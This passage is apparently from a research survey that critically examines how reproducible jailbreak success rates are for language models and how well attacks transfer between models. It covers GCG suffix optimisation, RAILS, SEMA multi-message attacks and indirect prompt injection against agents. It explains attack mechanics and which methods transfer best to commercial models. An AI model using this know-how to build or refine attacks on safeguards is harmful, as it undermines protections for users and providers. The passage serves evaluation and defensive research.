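Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same AdvBench requests and the same GPT-4o judge. They ran each attack from scratch on each model, so the results do not measure how well stored prompts transfer. They kept each attack's original settings, so some attacks used far more computation than others.

The mean ASR was 78.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% for GPT-4o and 71.4% for Qwen3-14B, but only 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. Results on the two more resistant models varied widely between attacks. Six attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while another succeeded on 94% of requests. Half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, yet one called Mousetrap reached 82%. A developer who tested that model with only a handful of attacks could easily have missed Mousetrap.

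The ranking of attacks also changed. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's replies averaged 71.5%, while attacks that draw many independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the first group averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%.

These results also show why an attack should be tested on its original model first. The rebuilt version of TAP scored 86% on GPT-4o in the paper's own test, close to the published 94%, but 0% on GPT-5.1. An evaluator who started with GPT-5.1 might have spent days looking for a mistake in her code.

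### Why a prompt that worked once may fail again

Fang and colleagues compared average rates. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked about individual prompts. They had noticed that a prompt from an attack with a published ASR of 80% might work only five times in ten, even on the model used to find it. They proposed counting a prompt as a success only if the judge returns a harmful verdict k times out of k:

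CAS(k) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ,

where each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise, and CAS stands for "consistency for attack success". The ASR at k is then the share of prompts with a CAS of 1. If each verdict is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, a prompt passes with probability p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, that is about 35%, whereas the chance of at least one harmful verdict in ten is practically 100%.

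The study tested PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N and Crescendo, which works towards the harmful request over several messages, on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges and ran each attack with five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge compared. For PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. If every PAIR prompt had had the same 96% chance of a harmful verdict, only about 66% would have passed ten times in a row, so the failures probably came from a minority of borderline cases.

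This looks like evidence that the target models refused when asked again, but it isn't. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it no longer picked its verdicts partly at random, the decline disappeared completely. The drop of 12 to 24 points therefore measures how often the judge changed its mind. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points, and Crescendo fell from 86% to 32% when ten harmful verdicts were required. (The introduction to the paper describes this effect as inflating the ASR, but the results show the opposite.)

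The sample size is also unclear. The discussion of random seeds refers to ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the ASR by ten points, but the appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. With five seeds, an ASR of 80% would have a 95% interval of about 67% to 89% for ten prompts and 79% to 81% for 1,000. The effect of the judge's temperature is too large and regular to be sampling error, but the exact figures are less reliable.

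The retests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* give better evidence about the targets themselves. Only about 30% of repeats succeeded at a temperature of 1. Setting the target's temperature to 0 raised the rate only from 46.0% to 51.7% for Claude Sonnet and left it at about 15% for Gemini Pro. It did make the results for each prompt more consistent, with most prompts either working or failing nearly every time. A likely explanation is that many of the original successes were replies the model rarely gives, and at a temperature of 0 it almost always gives its most probable reply.

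Commercial models' replies vary even at a temperature of 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at this setting. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* attributes such variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way providers spread the computation over many machines. A single replay of an attack can therefore fail even if the evaluator has copied every setting.

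### The translation attack on GPT-4

An older case shows that a prompt can get the same kind of reply again and still not be a useful jailbreak. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Their paper included the beginning of a reply that appeared to give instructions for making an explosive. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues describe trying to reproduce this result in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024). They published their test in the StrongREJECT study by Souly and colleagues.

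They translated the same request with Google Translate, as Yong and colleagues had done, and sent it to the snapshot GPT-4-0613 at a temperature of 0. Because the output still varied, they printed three replies. All three began much like the published one but contained no useful information about explosives, only general advice to plan the work, collect some materials, put the parts together and test the result. An earlier snapshot, GPT-4-0314, gave similar replies.

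The replay succeeded in the sense that GPT-4 again went along with the request, but its reply was not useful. The original reply may not have been useful either, but Yong and colleagues printed only part of it. Three replies to one request cannot refute a success rate of 43% over many requests. However, when Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks with their own judge, the scores were usually well below those in the papers that had introduced them. Different models and requests may explain some of the difference, but the judge probably accounts for much of it. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translation scored 96.0% or 2.7% depending on the judge.

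### How a rate can hold while prompts fail

Fang and colleagues could reproduce most published rates to within a few points, even though individual prompts are so unreliable, because an average can stay the same while the prompts that succeed change. If 100 prompts each work 60% of the time, two separate runs will both give an ASR of about 60%, yet about 48 of the prompts will succeed in one run and fail in the other. A set in which 60 prompts always work and 40 never do would also score 60% both times. Only sending each prompt repeatedly can distinguish the two sets. The difference matters to anyone who wants to store the prompts, since the second set contains 60 dependable attacks and the first contains none.

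Reproducing an attack can likewise fail to expose a weak success criterion. A judge that counts every reply without a refusal as a success will make the same mistake in both tests, so the two rates will agree. Fang and colleagues deliberately kept each paper's own definition of success. That is right for checking a published number, but a close match then doesn't show that the replies were harmful. The translation attack might well have passed such a test.

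### What a report must record

Monteuuis and colleagues propose reporting at least the number of harmful verdicts required to accept a prompt during the search, the number required in the final test, and the judge's temperature. They consider the target's temperature and the random seed less important because neither changed which attack performed best. That is reasonable for ranking attacks, but reproducing a particular rate requires knowing both, since the target's temperature changed the ASR by up to 18 points and the seed usually changed it by up to 20.

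The chat template, the pattern of markers that a program puts around the system prompt and the user's message before the model reads them, also belongs on the list. With an open model, the evaluator's own software usually adds these markers, and two programs may add them differently. Fang and colleagues suspect that details of this kind, along with the limit on reply length, explain why the rebuilt ISA attack fell 16 points short. Their agents had found no difference in logic between the rebuilt attack and the original.

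| What to record | How it has affected results |
|---|---|
| Target model: snapshot, dates of the test, own computer or hosted service | *JailbreakBench* found differences of up to 3 points between local and hosted copies of the same model |
| System prompt, chat template and any filters | Fang and colleagues suspect message formatting in a shortfall of 16 points |
| Sampling: temperature, limits on word choice, maximum length of reply | Temperature alone moved the ASR by up to 18 points for Monteuuis and colleagues |
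| Seeds for the search and the replies, and the number of complete runs | Up to 20 points in most of their tests, and 50 in one |
| Attempts: prompts per request, replies per prompt, retries and the rule for stopping | Stronger retries contributed to an overshoot of 20 points for Fang and colleagues |
| Judge: model and version, instructions, scoring formula, threshold, temperature | The judge's temperature moved the ASR by up to 54 points for Monteuuis and colleagues |
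| Attack: version of the code, settings, templates and helper models | On Mistral-7B, PAIR scored 69% with the best of three templates and 88% with all three combined, according to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* |

Settings need to be recorded exactly. For two of their models, Nguyen and colleagues give the temperature (0.8), top-k (40), top-p (0.9), repetition penalty (1.1), context length (2,048 tokens) and seed (0), which is enough detail for someone else to copy. They also report that the thesis behind their paper printed the StrongREJECT formula without the step that rescales the two ratings from 1–5 to 0–1. Anyone who followed the printed formula and kept the threshold of 0.5 would have counted every reply without a refusal as a success, because the lowest possible average would have been 1.

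Recording the seed may not be enough to reproduce results from a hosted model or judge. *JailbreakBench* warns that a GPT-4 judge can give varying results even with a fixed seed, and the benchmark's leaderboard automatically stores the date of each evaluation. Evaluators should therefore also save every prompt, reply and verdict, and share them privately if publishing them would be dangerous. Once a provider withdraws a model snapshot, nobody can repeat the test, but others can still grade the saved replies.

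## Testing whether optimised suffixes work on other models

GCG optimises a suffix on one or a few models, using no information about any others. In 2023, Zou and colleagues nevertheless reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. Later studies have found transfer much less dependable, partly because they tested different models and partly because they counted successes differently.

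### What GCG minimises

GCG minimises the loss L(x) = −log p(y | x), where x is the request plus the suffix and y is the affirmative opening. A language model produces one token at a time, so if y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₕ, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₕ | x, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁).

The loss is therefore a sum with one term for each token. If an opening has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of 0.35 and the loss is 1.05. If the probability of the first token drops to 0.01, as it might in a model that is likely to refuse, the loss rises to 5.55.

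Zou and colleagues optimised the suffix to produce an opening that repeats the request. They chose this over a complete harmful answer, which would tie the suffix to one wording of one answer when the model could give many others. They also chose it over the first token alone, because the suffix could then make the model change the subject to something harmless and still begin with an agreeable word.

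For a universal suffix s, GCG adds up the losses over all the source models m and all the requests xⱼ used in the search:

total loss(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(xⱼ + s).

This sum has no term for the target model, so any success on that model is a side effect of optimising the suffix on others. Researchers hope that a suffix fitted to several models and requests depends on something that other models share.

A low loss doesn't guarantee success even on the source model. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* that a model can produce the affirmative opening and then refuse. A target model may also comply using different wording, even when the exact opening is improbable. In one search by Zou and colleagues, success on closed models rose and then fell, although the loss on the source models had not risen again. An evaluator therefore can't use the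 source loss to predict transfer, and has to send the suffix to the target and judge the replies.

### The same text in different tokens

GCG chooses tokens, but a stored suffix is text, which each model splits with its own tokenizer. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Qwen 7B has 151,643. Different vocabularies are an obstacle to searching on several models at once, because GCG's gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, and gradients from two different vocabularies can't simply be added together. Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2 in one search for this reason. The difference matters less once the search is finished, since anyone can send the resulting text to any model.

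Nurlanov and colleagues measured how much a suffix's tokens change when a different tokenizer splits it. Across pairs of six tokenizers, an average of 49% of one vocabulary also existed in the other. When two tokenizers split the same suffix, 84.0% of the tokens from one also appeared in the other's output for suffixes found using several source models, compared with 81.1% for suffixes found using one. The researchers take this difference as evidence that searching on several models finds patterns that survive a change of tokenizer.

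The difference is too small to explain much. Most of it comes from Baichuan2, which was neither a source nor a target in their transfer tests. Without that model, the averages recalculated from their figures are 88.9% and 87.9%. Their measurements still show that changing the tokenizer alters these suffixes less than the vocabulary sizes would suggest.

Some suffixes also contain words a reader can understand. Zou and colleagues found one with a phrase that was roughly a request for the affirmative opening, although the search had started from an arbitrary string. A model that follows instructions might respond to such a phrase regardless of how its tokenizer splits it. Other suffixes had much less discernible meaning.

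Tokenisation can even make a suffix fail on the model it was optimised for. The search scores a sequence of tokens, but when a program converts that sequence to text and reads it back, the tokeniser may divide it differently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) therefore discarded candidates whose tokens changed in this process. If a published suffix fails on its original model, the evaluator should first check that she has the same tokens, since losing a space or unusual character in copying could change them.

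### The transfer results of 2023

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, using different random seeds, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They used 25 requests to optimise each suffix, then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 other requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that succeeded.

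| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A plain instruction to open affirmatively | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
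| Any of the three suffixes or the joined text | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The figures in the last row are the highest, but they count a request as a success if at least one of four texts worked. PaLM-2 gave eight replies per prompt, so a request to it could have up to 32 chances to succeed. The best rates for a single ordinary suffix were 47.4% on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4, 37.6% on Claude 1, 1.8% on Claude 2 and 36.1% on PaLM-2.

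The paper reports its highest success rates inconsistently. The running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, and the introduction gives up to 84% for the two models. Whether the attack works more than half the time on GPT-4 depends on which figure is right. The table is the better source to cite because it at least states how its rows were counted.

Subtracting the baseline makes little difference for GPT-3.5, where the best single suffix still adds 45.6 points. For GPT-4, it reduces the suffix's success rate of 34.5% to a gain of 26.5 points. The plain instruction is a stricter comparison than the baseline because it is a request for the same opening in ordinary words, and the suffix beat it on GPT-4 by 21.4 points. The suffixes therefore transferred to both OpenAI models, but the most favourable row overstates what a single suffix could do.

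The highest success rate on Claude 2 was 2.1%, or eight of 388 requests. The paper also includes a harmful reply from Claude 2, but the researchers got it by adding a handwritten exchange before the request. That reply shows that a person could adapt the attack to Claude 2, but not that a stored suffix works there by itself.

Claude 1's results changed most with the choice of source models. The better Vicuna-only suffix succeeded on 2.6% of requests, and the suffix fitted to both Vicuna and Guanaco models succeeded on 37.6%. The extra source models may not explain this difference, because only one suffix was fitted to the larger set, and another search on the same four models might have given a very different result. On GPT-4, the larger set did slightly worse.

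### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated GCG searches more systematically and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. Six of these, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had received safety training through preference optimisation. They reused three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, the two sizes of Vicuna, and the two Vicunas with two Guanacos. They ran three searches for each set and reported the mean baseline-adjusted ASR, with Llama Guard as the judge.

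Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training for safety. Transfer to the six preference-trained models was particularly poor, and mean transfer was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β. The researchers set negative differences to zero, but these three models had none, because they had given no harmful replies to the requests without a suffix.

Next, the researchers ran searches on the preference-trained models themselves, in case the source models had been the problem. They still found no consistent transfer. Suffixes fitted to Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and the reverse also failed. This is only limited evidence that two sizes of one model can require different attacks, because the attack barely worked on Llama-2-13B even when fitted to it. Two of the three suffixes fitted to that model produced no harmful reply to any of the 25 requests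 used in the search, and the mean success rate across the three was 4%. The remaining suffix must therefore have succeeded on about three requests, which left almost nothing that could transfer.

Models trained only on sample answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat to see whether it would acquire the chat model's resistance. Without a suffix, the trained model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the chat model, giving harmful replies to an average of 0.2% across five sets of requests. But GCG found effective suffixes for it within the first few steps of the search. A high refusal rate on requests without a suffix is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist one.

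The study doesn't prove that preference training blocks transfer, because the six models also differ from the others in their developers, data and amount of safety training. GPT-3.5 is a counterexample, because OpenAI used preference training for it and Meade and colleagues still reproduced transfer to it, though with a judge that looked for refusal phrases. They found little transfer to GPT-4, but they give less weight to the results for both models because OpenAI might have blocked such suffixes or added filters without their knowledge.

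They also replicated several results on open models using the original method and judge. Their success rate on Vicuna-7B closely matched the published one, and their rates on four models tested with the 388 requests were reasonably near the published rates. Some of those four, including Guanaco-7B, were also source models, so the results on them don't count as transfer.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* was originally titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, with "universal" referring to transfer between models rather than success with many requests. The new title fits the evidence better. The researchers claim that most GCG runs fail to find a good suffix, and that suffixes from one source set don't work on a majority of other models. They don't rule out that a suffix could transfer to a preference-trained model.

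### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main transfer targets | Commercial models and open models, mostly without preference training | 13 open models, six of them preference-trained |
| Requests in the main transfer test | 388 not used in the search | The 25 used in the search |
| Judge | Refusal phrases, with possible human review | Llama Guard |
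| Baseline | Listed separately | Subtracted |
| Searches | Two on Vicuna, one on Vicuna and Guanaco | Three for every source set |
| Main result | Best suffix, or any of several | Mean of three suffixes |

The choice of target models explains much of the disagreement. Suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5 and MPT but hardly at all to Gemma and Starling. Zou and colleagues suspected that suffixes transferred unusually well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained that model on ChatGPT's replies.

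Differences between the judges may explain another part. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, GCG's success rate fell by more than half when the StrongREJECT rubric replaced a list of refusal phrases. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, which differs from both. It judged only the first 64 tokens of each reply, and it assessed harmfulness without checking whether the reply helped with the request.

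Subtracting the baseline explains very little of the lower rates. It removes less than two percentage points from the original result for GPT-3.5 and changes nothing for the three models with a mean of zero, because their baselines were also zero. It would matter more for Koala-7B, which gave harmful replies to 32% of the requests without a suffix. The choice of requests doesn't explain the lower rates either, since suffixes fitted to a set of requests would normally work at least as well on those requests as on new ones.

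Reported success rates can depend heavily on how many searches a study runs and whether it reports the best or average result. Meade and colleagues ran three searches in their replication on Llama-2-7B. On the requests used to find the suffixes, the best suffix succeeded on 84.6%, close to the published 88%, but the mean was only 50.0%. The mean and standard deviation imply that the other two succeeded on about 35% and 31%. On new requests, the best suffix reached 59.7% and the mean was 38.0%, compared with 84% in the original study. All these rates are for the source model, so suffixes can differ widely even before a study tests transfer.

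Different ways of summarising the same results can give very different success rates. Suppose three suffixes from the same source succeed on 60%, 10% and 5% of requests on a target model. The best rate is 60%, the mean is 25%, and the share of requests broken by at least one suffix is between 60% and 75%, depending on how much their successes overlap. The best rate is more useful to a developer who fears that someone will search repeatedly and publish the best result, and the mean to a researcher who wants to know what one run of GCG usually produces.

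Reporting the success rate for every suffix would make transfer results easier to interpret. Zou and colleagues chose the better of their two Vicuna suffixes separately for each commercial model, so a single row in their table may combine results from different suffixes. Their chart for open models is even harder to interpret, because in the text they describe its bars as the highest rate among three suffixes, but in the caption they describe them as an average.

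### A matrix of sources and targets

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open models with about 7 billion parameters, using 100 requests. GPT-4 judged all the results, so they can be compared across several source and target models. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the position of the optimised tokens matters, so they tested each string both after the request, where GCG normally puts it, and before it. They counted a success if either version worked.

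That count allows two attempts, but the paper also gives the increase from one attempt to two, so the ordinary suffix results can be calculated. In the table below, the first number is the percentage of requests that succeeded with the string in its original position, and the number in brackets is the percentage that succeeded in either position.

| Source model | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
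|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11 (12) | 0 (0) | 33 (39) | 0 (0) | 25 (61) |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 (27) | 45 (46) | 34 (43) | 0 (0) | 15 (52) |
| Mistral | 11 (13) | 1 (1) | 94 (94) | 0 (0) | 19 (63) |
| Llama 2 | 20 (25) | 4 (5) | 44 (59) | 40 (41) | 24 (73) |
| Vicuna | 10 (12) | 1 (1) | 34 (44) | 0 (0) | 91 (97) |

When the source and target models differ, the results depend more on the target than on the source. No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, while some suffixes from every source worked on Mistral. An evaluator could therefore conclude that suffixes transfer fairly well or not at all, depending on whether they tested only Mistral or only Llama 2.

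These success rates cover all 100 requests, including those for which the search failed on the source model, so they are not transfer rates. In the DeepSeek row, for example, only 11 strings worked on DeepSeek itself, but 33 worked on Mistral. At least 22 of those 33 must therefore have failed on DeepSeek. Those 22 can't have been working DeepSeek jailbreaks that transferred, and Mistral may have answered some of the requests even without the suffix.

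Testing the requests without suffixes would show how much the suffixes contributed, but Eddoubi and colleagues don't subtract this baseline. The baseline is especially important for Vicuna, where strings from other models succeeded on 15% to 25% of requests in the ordinary suffix position. Vicuna answered 24% of requests without any suffix in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the suffixes may have added little or nothing.

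The success rates on Vicuna rose sharply when strings could also go before the request. For strings found on Llama 2, the rate rose from 24% to 73%. The search had not optimised the strings for that position, so their success there may have had little to do with the optimisation. Random strings of the same length would be a useful control. If they do nearly as well, the target is probably sensitive to disruption in general, and the result is weak evidence that a particular suffix transferred.

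### Within one family and across families

Hofer and colleagues give more recent evidence on transfer within a model family, meaning versions from the same developer and generation. They studied agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and banking software. The attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for.

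This is not strictly a jailbreak test, because the agent may readily send an email when its user asks, so a successful attack need not overcome any training to refuse. The test is still relevant to suffix transfer because the researchers used a version of GCG with a similar objective. They optimised 30 tokens, 15 before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, to make the agent more likely to confirm that it will carry out the instruction. A program judged success by checking whether the action had happened, which avoids most of the problems with judges of written replies.

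Hofer and colleagues selected 20 combinations of user task and attack for which GCG had already worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then replayed the stored strings on seven other models. They used strings from up to four searches per combination and tested each string six times. Some strings were optimised for one combination, and others to work across many tasks. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the attack succeeded.

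| Target model | String found for one task | String found for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2 | Below 2 |

The paper's caption gives the attack's success rate within the Qwen family as about 25% to 36%. That range fits the two ordinary models, but the rate was about 22% on the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers. Outside the family, the attack almost completely failed, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where its success rate was 7.7%.

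Using only strings that worked on the source model makes this a better test of transfer than one that includes failures. The figures therefore don't estimate how often a new GCG search would yield a transferable string. Across all 80 combinations, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23.0% of the time with task-specific strings and 24.1% with the others.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the source rates come from the same six tests used to choose which strings to keep. If they do, selection has inflated them. For example, if strings with a true success rate of 10% were kept only when they succeeded at least once in six tests, the kept strings would show an average rate of about 21% in those tests. Selection could then explain some of the apparent drop between Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen models.

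On the other hand, the transfer test may overstate how well the suffixes work on the larger Qwen models. It has no baseline for how often those models obey the attacker's instruction without optimised tokens, so part of their 22% to 36% may have nothing to do with the tokens. In the main experiments, inserting the instruction alone worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks, 20% in the banking tasks and almost never in the other two groups, for an average of roughly 11%. The missing baseline hardly affects the results for GPT-5 and Claude, since subtracting one could only lower rates that are already close to zero.

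These strings worked better on Qwen models than on the commercial models, but the comparison doesn't establish why they failed there. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ from Qwen in training, data and design all at once. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the attack kept much of its success on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. GPT-5 was also hard to attack directly. Another automated search that used GPT-5's own responses succeeded only about 5% of the time.

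Being in the same family did not help suffixes transfer in the experiments with Llama 2. This seems to conflict with the Qwen result partly because Hofer and colleagues kept only strings that had worked on the source model, while Meade and colleagues also kept failed ones. Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. These three cases suggest that shared ancestry can make transfer more likely when the suffix works well on its source and the target is not much more resistant, but they don't provide a general rate for transfer within a family.

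Hofer and colleagues also used only one source model. They acknowledge that optimising on several models together might improve transfer to other families. The next study tried this approach.

### Higher rates from search without gradients

Nurlanov and colleagues developed RAILS, which changes tokens at random and keeps the change with the lowest loss. It needs output probabilities from the source models but no gradients, so it can tokenize a candidate suffix with each model's own tokenizer. The search can therefore combine models with different tokenizers, which GCG could not easily do.

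The reported transfer rates for RAILS are 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 53.5%, 19.5% and 12.5% for GCG suffixes optimised on several models. These figures suggest a large improvement on two of the three targets, but RAILS could try up to 20 different prompts per request and succeeded if any of them worked. The paper gives no transfer rate for a single prompt.

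The extra attempts made little difference on Llama 2, the source model, where RAILS succeeded on 80% of requests with the full set of prompts and 78% with one. They may still have mattered on the commercial models. The researchers had selected the prompts for success on Llama 2, so one was usually enough there, but an attacker might need to try many prompts on a new model if the first works poorly. The comparison also lacks a test in which the commercial models receive each bare request the same number of times.

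The three headline success rates come from two different sets of source models, and no single set in the study achieved all three. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together succeeded 82.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 51.2% on Gemini, but only 12.2% on GPT-4. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised the GPT-4 rate to 22.0% but lowered the other two to 61.0% and 41.5%. An evaluator who has to choose source models before the test should not expect one set to give the best result on every target.

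The number of requests was also small. The RAILS rates are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, which would make the improvement on GPT-4 a change from five successes to nine. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for those two success rates would be about 5% to 26% and 12% to 37%. The GPT-4 results don't support the paper's conclusion that more varied source models consistently improve transfer, because Llama 2 alone gave a success rate of 14.6%, higher than the 12.2% from the three-model set that included it.

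None of these results shows that RAILS works on current commercial models. The GPT versions date from November 2023, and newer systems had replaced all three targets before the paper appeared in January 2026. Nurlanov and colleagues also left out separate safeguards, such as input and output filters, which a commercial service may use.

The tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are more recent, but they cannot confirm or refute the claims for RAILS because they used GCG strings from one source model and measured prompt injection. Those three models date from 2025 and also have successors. To test the higher claims on a current model, an evaluator would need to fix the source models and prompts in advance, confirm with new replies that the prompts still work on those source models, then send each prompt to the current model. The evaluator would also need to give the bare requests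 and random strings the same number of attempts, and report success for one prompt separately from success for at least one of twenty.

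## Testing whether attacks in ordinary language work on other models

GCG fits a suffix to the token probabilities of its source models, so there is no particular reason for it to work on another model. A jailbreak in ordinary language works through its meaning, for example by presenting the request as research for a novel. Any capable chat model can follow that pretext, whichever tokenizer it uses. Filters that look for improbable strings also let such jailbreaks through. One would therefore expect readable jailbreaks to transfer better than suffixes.

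Attacks in ordinary language may still fail to transfer. PAIR revises its prompts in response to one model's replies, so the prompts may exploit quirks of that model. A model that can follow a pretext may also recognise it as a pretext, and developers can add readable jailbreaks to their safety training. PAIR's prompts for GPT-4 usually worked on Vicuna but hardly ever on Llama-2.

### Readable prompts and suffixes in one experiment

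The SEMA experiments by Feng and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. SEMA trains a language model to write a whole series of up to seven messages before the conversation begins, whereas many other multi-message attacks choose each message after reading the target's reply. An evaluator can therefore store a SEMA series and replay it on any model.

Feng and colleagues sent the attacks that succeeded on a source model to a target model, with one attempt per request. They did the same with Jailbreak-R1, which writes single prompts in ordinary language, and ADV-LLM, which generates suffixes. The table gives the transfer rates, first for AdvBench requests and then for HarmBench.

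| Attack | Form | Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | Several readable messages | 85.1% / 78.0% | 92.6% / 88.6% | 91.1% / 87.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | One readable prompt | 36.7% / 40.8% | 31.7% / 26.5% | 44.0% / 41.2% |
| ADV-LLM | Request and suffix | 70.1% / 71.7% | 7.9% / 34.0% | 10.0% / 38.2% |

Comparing the two single-prompt attacks is the fairest test of readability, and the results are mixed. With AdvBench requests, Jailbreak-R1 transferred to GPT-4.1-mini about four times as often as ADV-LLM. With HarmBench requests, ADV-LLM's suffixes transferred better than Jailbreak-R1's prompts from Qwen and slightly worse from Llama. The suffixes also did much better against Llama-3.1-8B, but ADV-LLM had an advantage there because its developers had trained it against Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family.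 They also used HarmBench requests in the training, which may explain why the suffixes did better on that set.

SEMA transferred best in every column, but it differs from ADV-LLM in using several messages as well as in readability. Some of its advantage over the single-prompt attacks may come from those extra messages. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of SEMA with different message limits, success on Qwen2.5-3B rose as the limit increased to seven. The HarmBench figures are the better guide to performance on new requests, since SEMA's training used 80% of AdvBench.

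The 92.6% transfer rate also depends heavily on the target model. SEMA's AdvBench attacks worked on GPT-4.1-mini 83.3% of the time, whether or not they had worked on Qwen. If these rates describe the same attacks, we can work out how much success on Qwen mattered. SEMA succeeded on Qwen 79.9% of the time, so 74.0% of all attacks (0.799 × 92.6%) worked on both models. The other 9.3 points of GPT-4.1-mini's 83.3% must come from the 20.1% of attacks that had failed on Qwen, which means that about 46% of those worked on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that had worked on Qwen was therefore about twice as likely to work on GPT-4.1-mini as one that hadn't.

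SEMA did less well against GPT-OSS-20B, which is more resistant. A version trained from a different attacker model succeeded on 36.0% of AdvBench requests when scored by the judge used for the AdvBench column above, and on 57.7% when scored by the HarmBench classifier. ADV-LLM's suffixes almost never worked on GPT-OSS-20B.

### GCG and AutoDAN on very small models

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* tested whether jailbreaks transfer from large models to very small ones. The researchers ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on three large models with 50 requests, then replayed the resulting prompts on six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They wanted defenders to be able to run a prompt on a small model first and, if it produces unsafe text, block the prompt before it reaches the large model.

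On one of the small models, SmolLM-135M, the GCG prompts had a high transfer rate even when the researchers collected only one reply to each. AutoDAN's rates were less stable and changed more with the number of replies. An attack evidently doesn't have to be readable to carry over, but the study's measure can't show which method transfers better. For each request, it calculates

(1/b) × (number of b small-model replies that are unsafe, if the large model's reply is unsafe; otherwise 0),

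and then averages over the requests. The denominator includes attacks that failed on the source. Suppose GCG succeeds on 90% of requests on the large model and half of those attacks carry over, while AutoDAN succeeds on 40% and all of them carry over. GCG would score 45% and AutoDAN 40%, although AutoDAN's successful attacks transferred twice as often. To compare the methods, an evaluator would need to divide each score by the method's success rate on the source.

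The resulting alarm missed fewer GCG attacks than a filter that reads only the prompt, 57% fewer on average for one version. The reduction for AutoDAN was only 7.74%. This difference doesn't show that GCG transferred better either, because the reduction also depends on how many attacks the filter already caught. With Llama-3-70B as the target, the filter caught 71.6% of AutoDAN's prompts.

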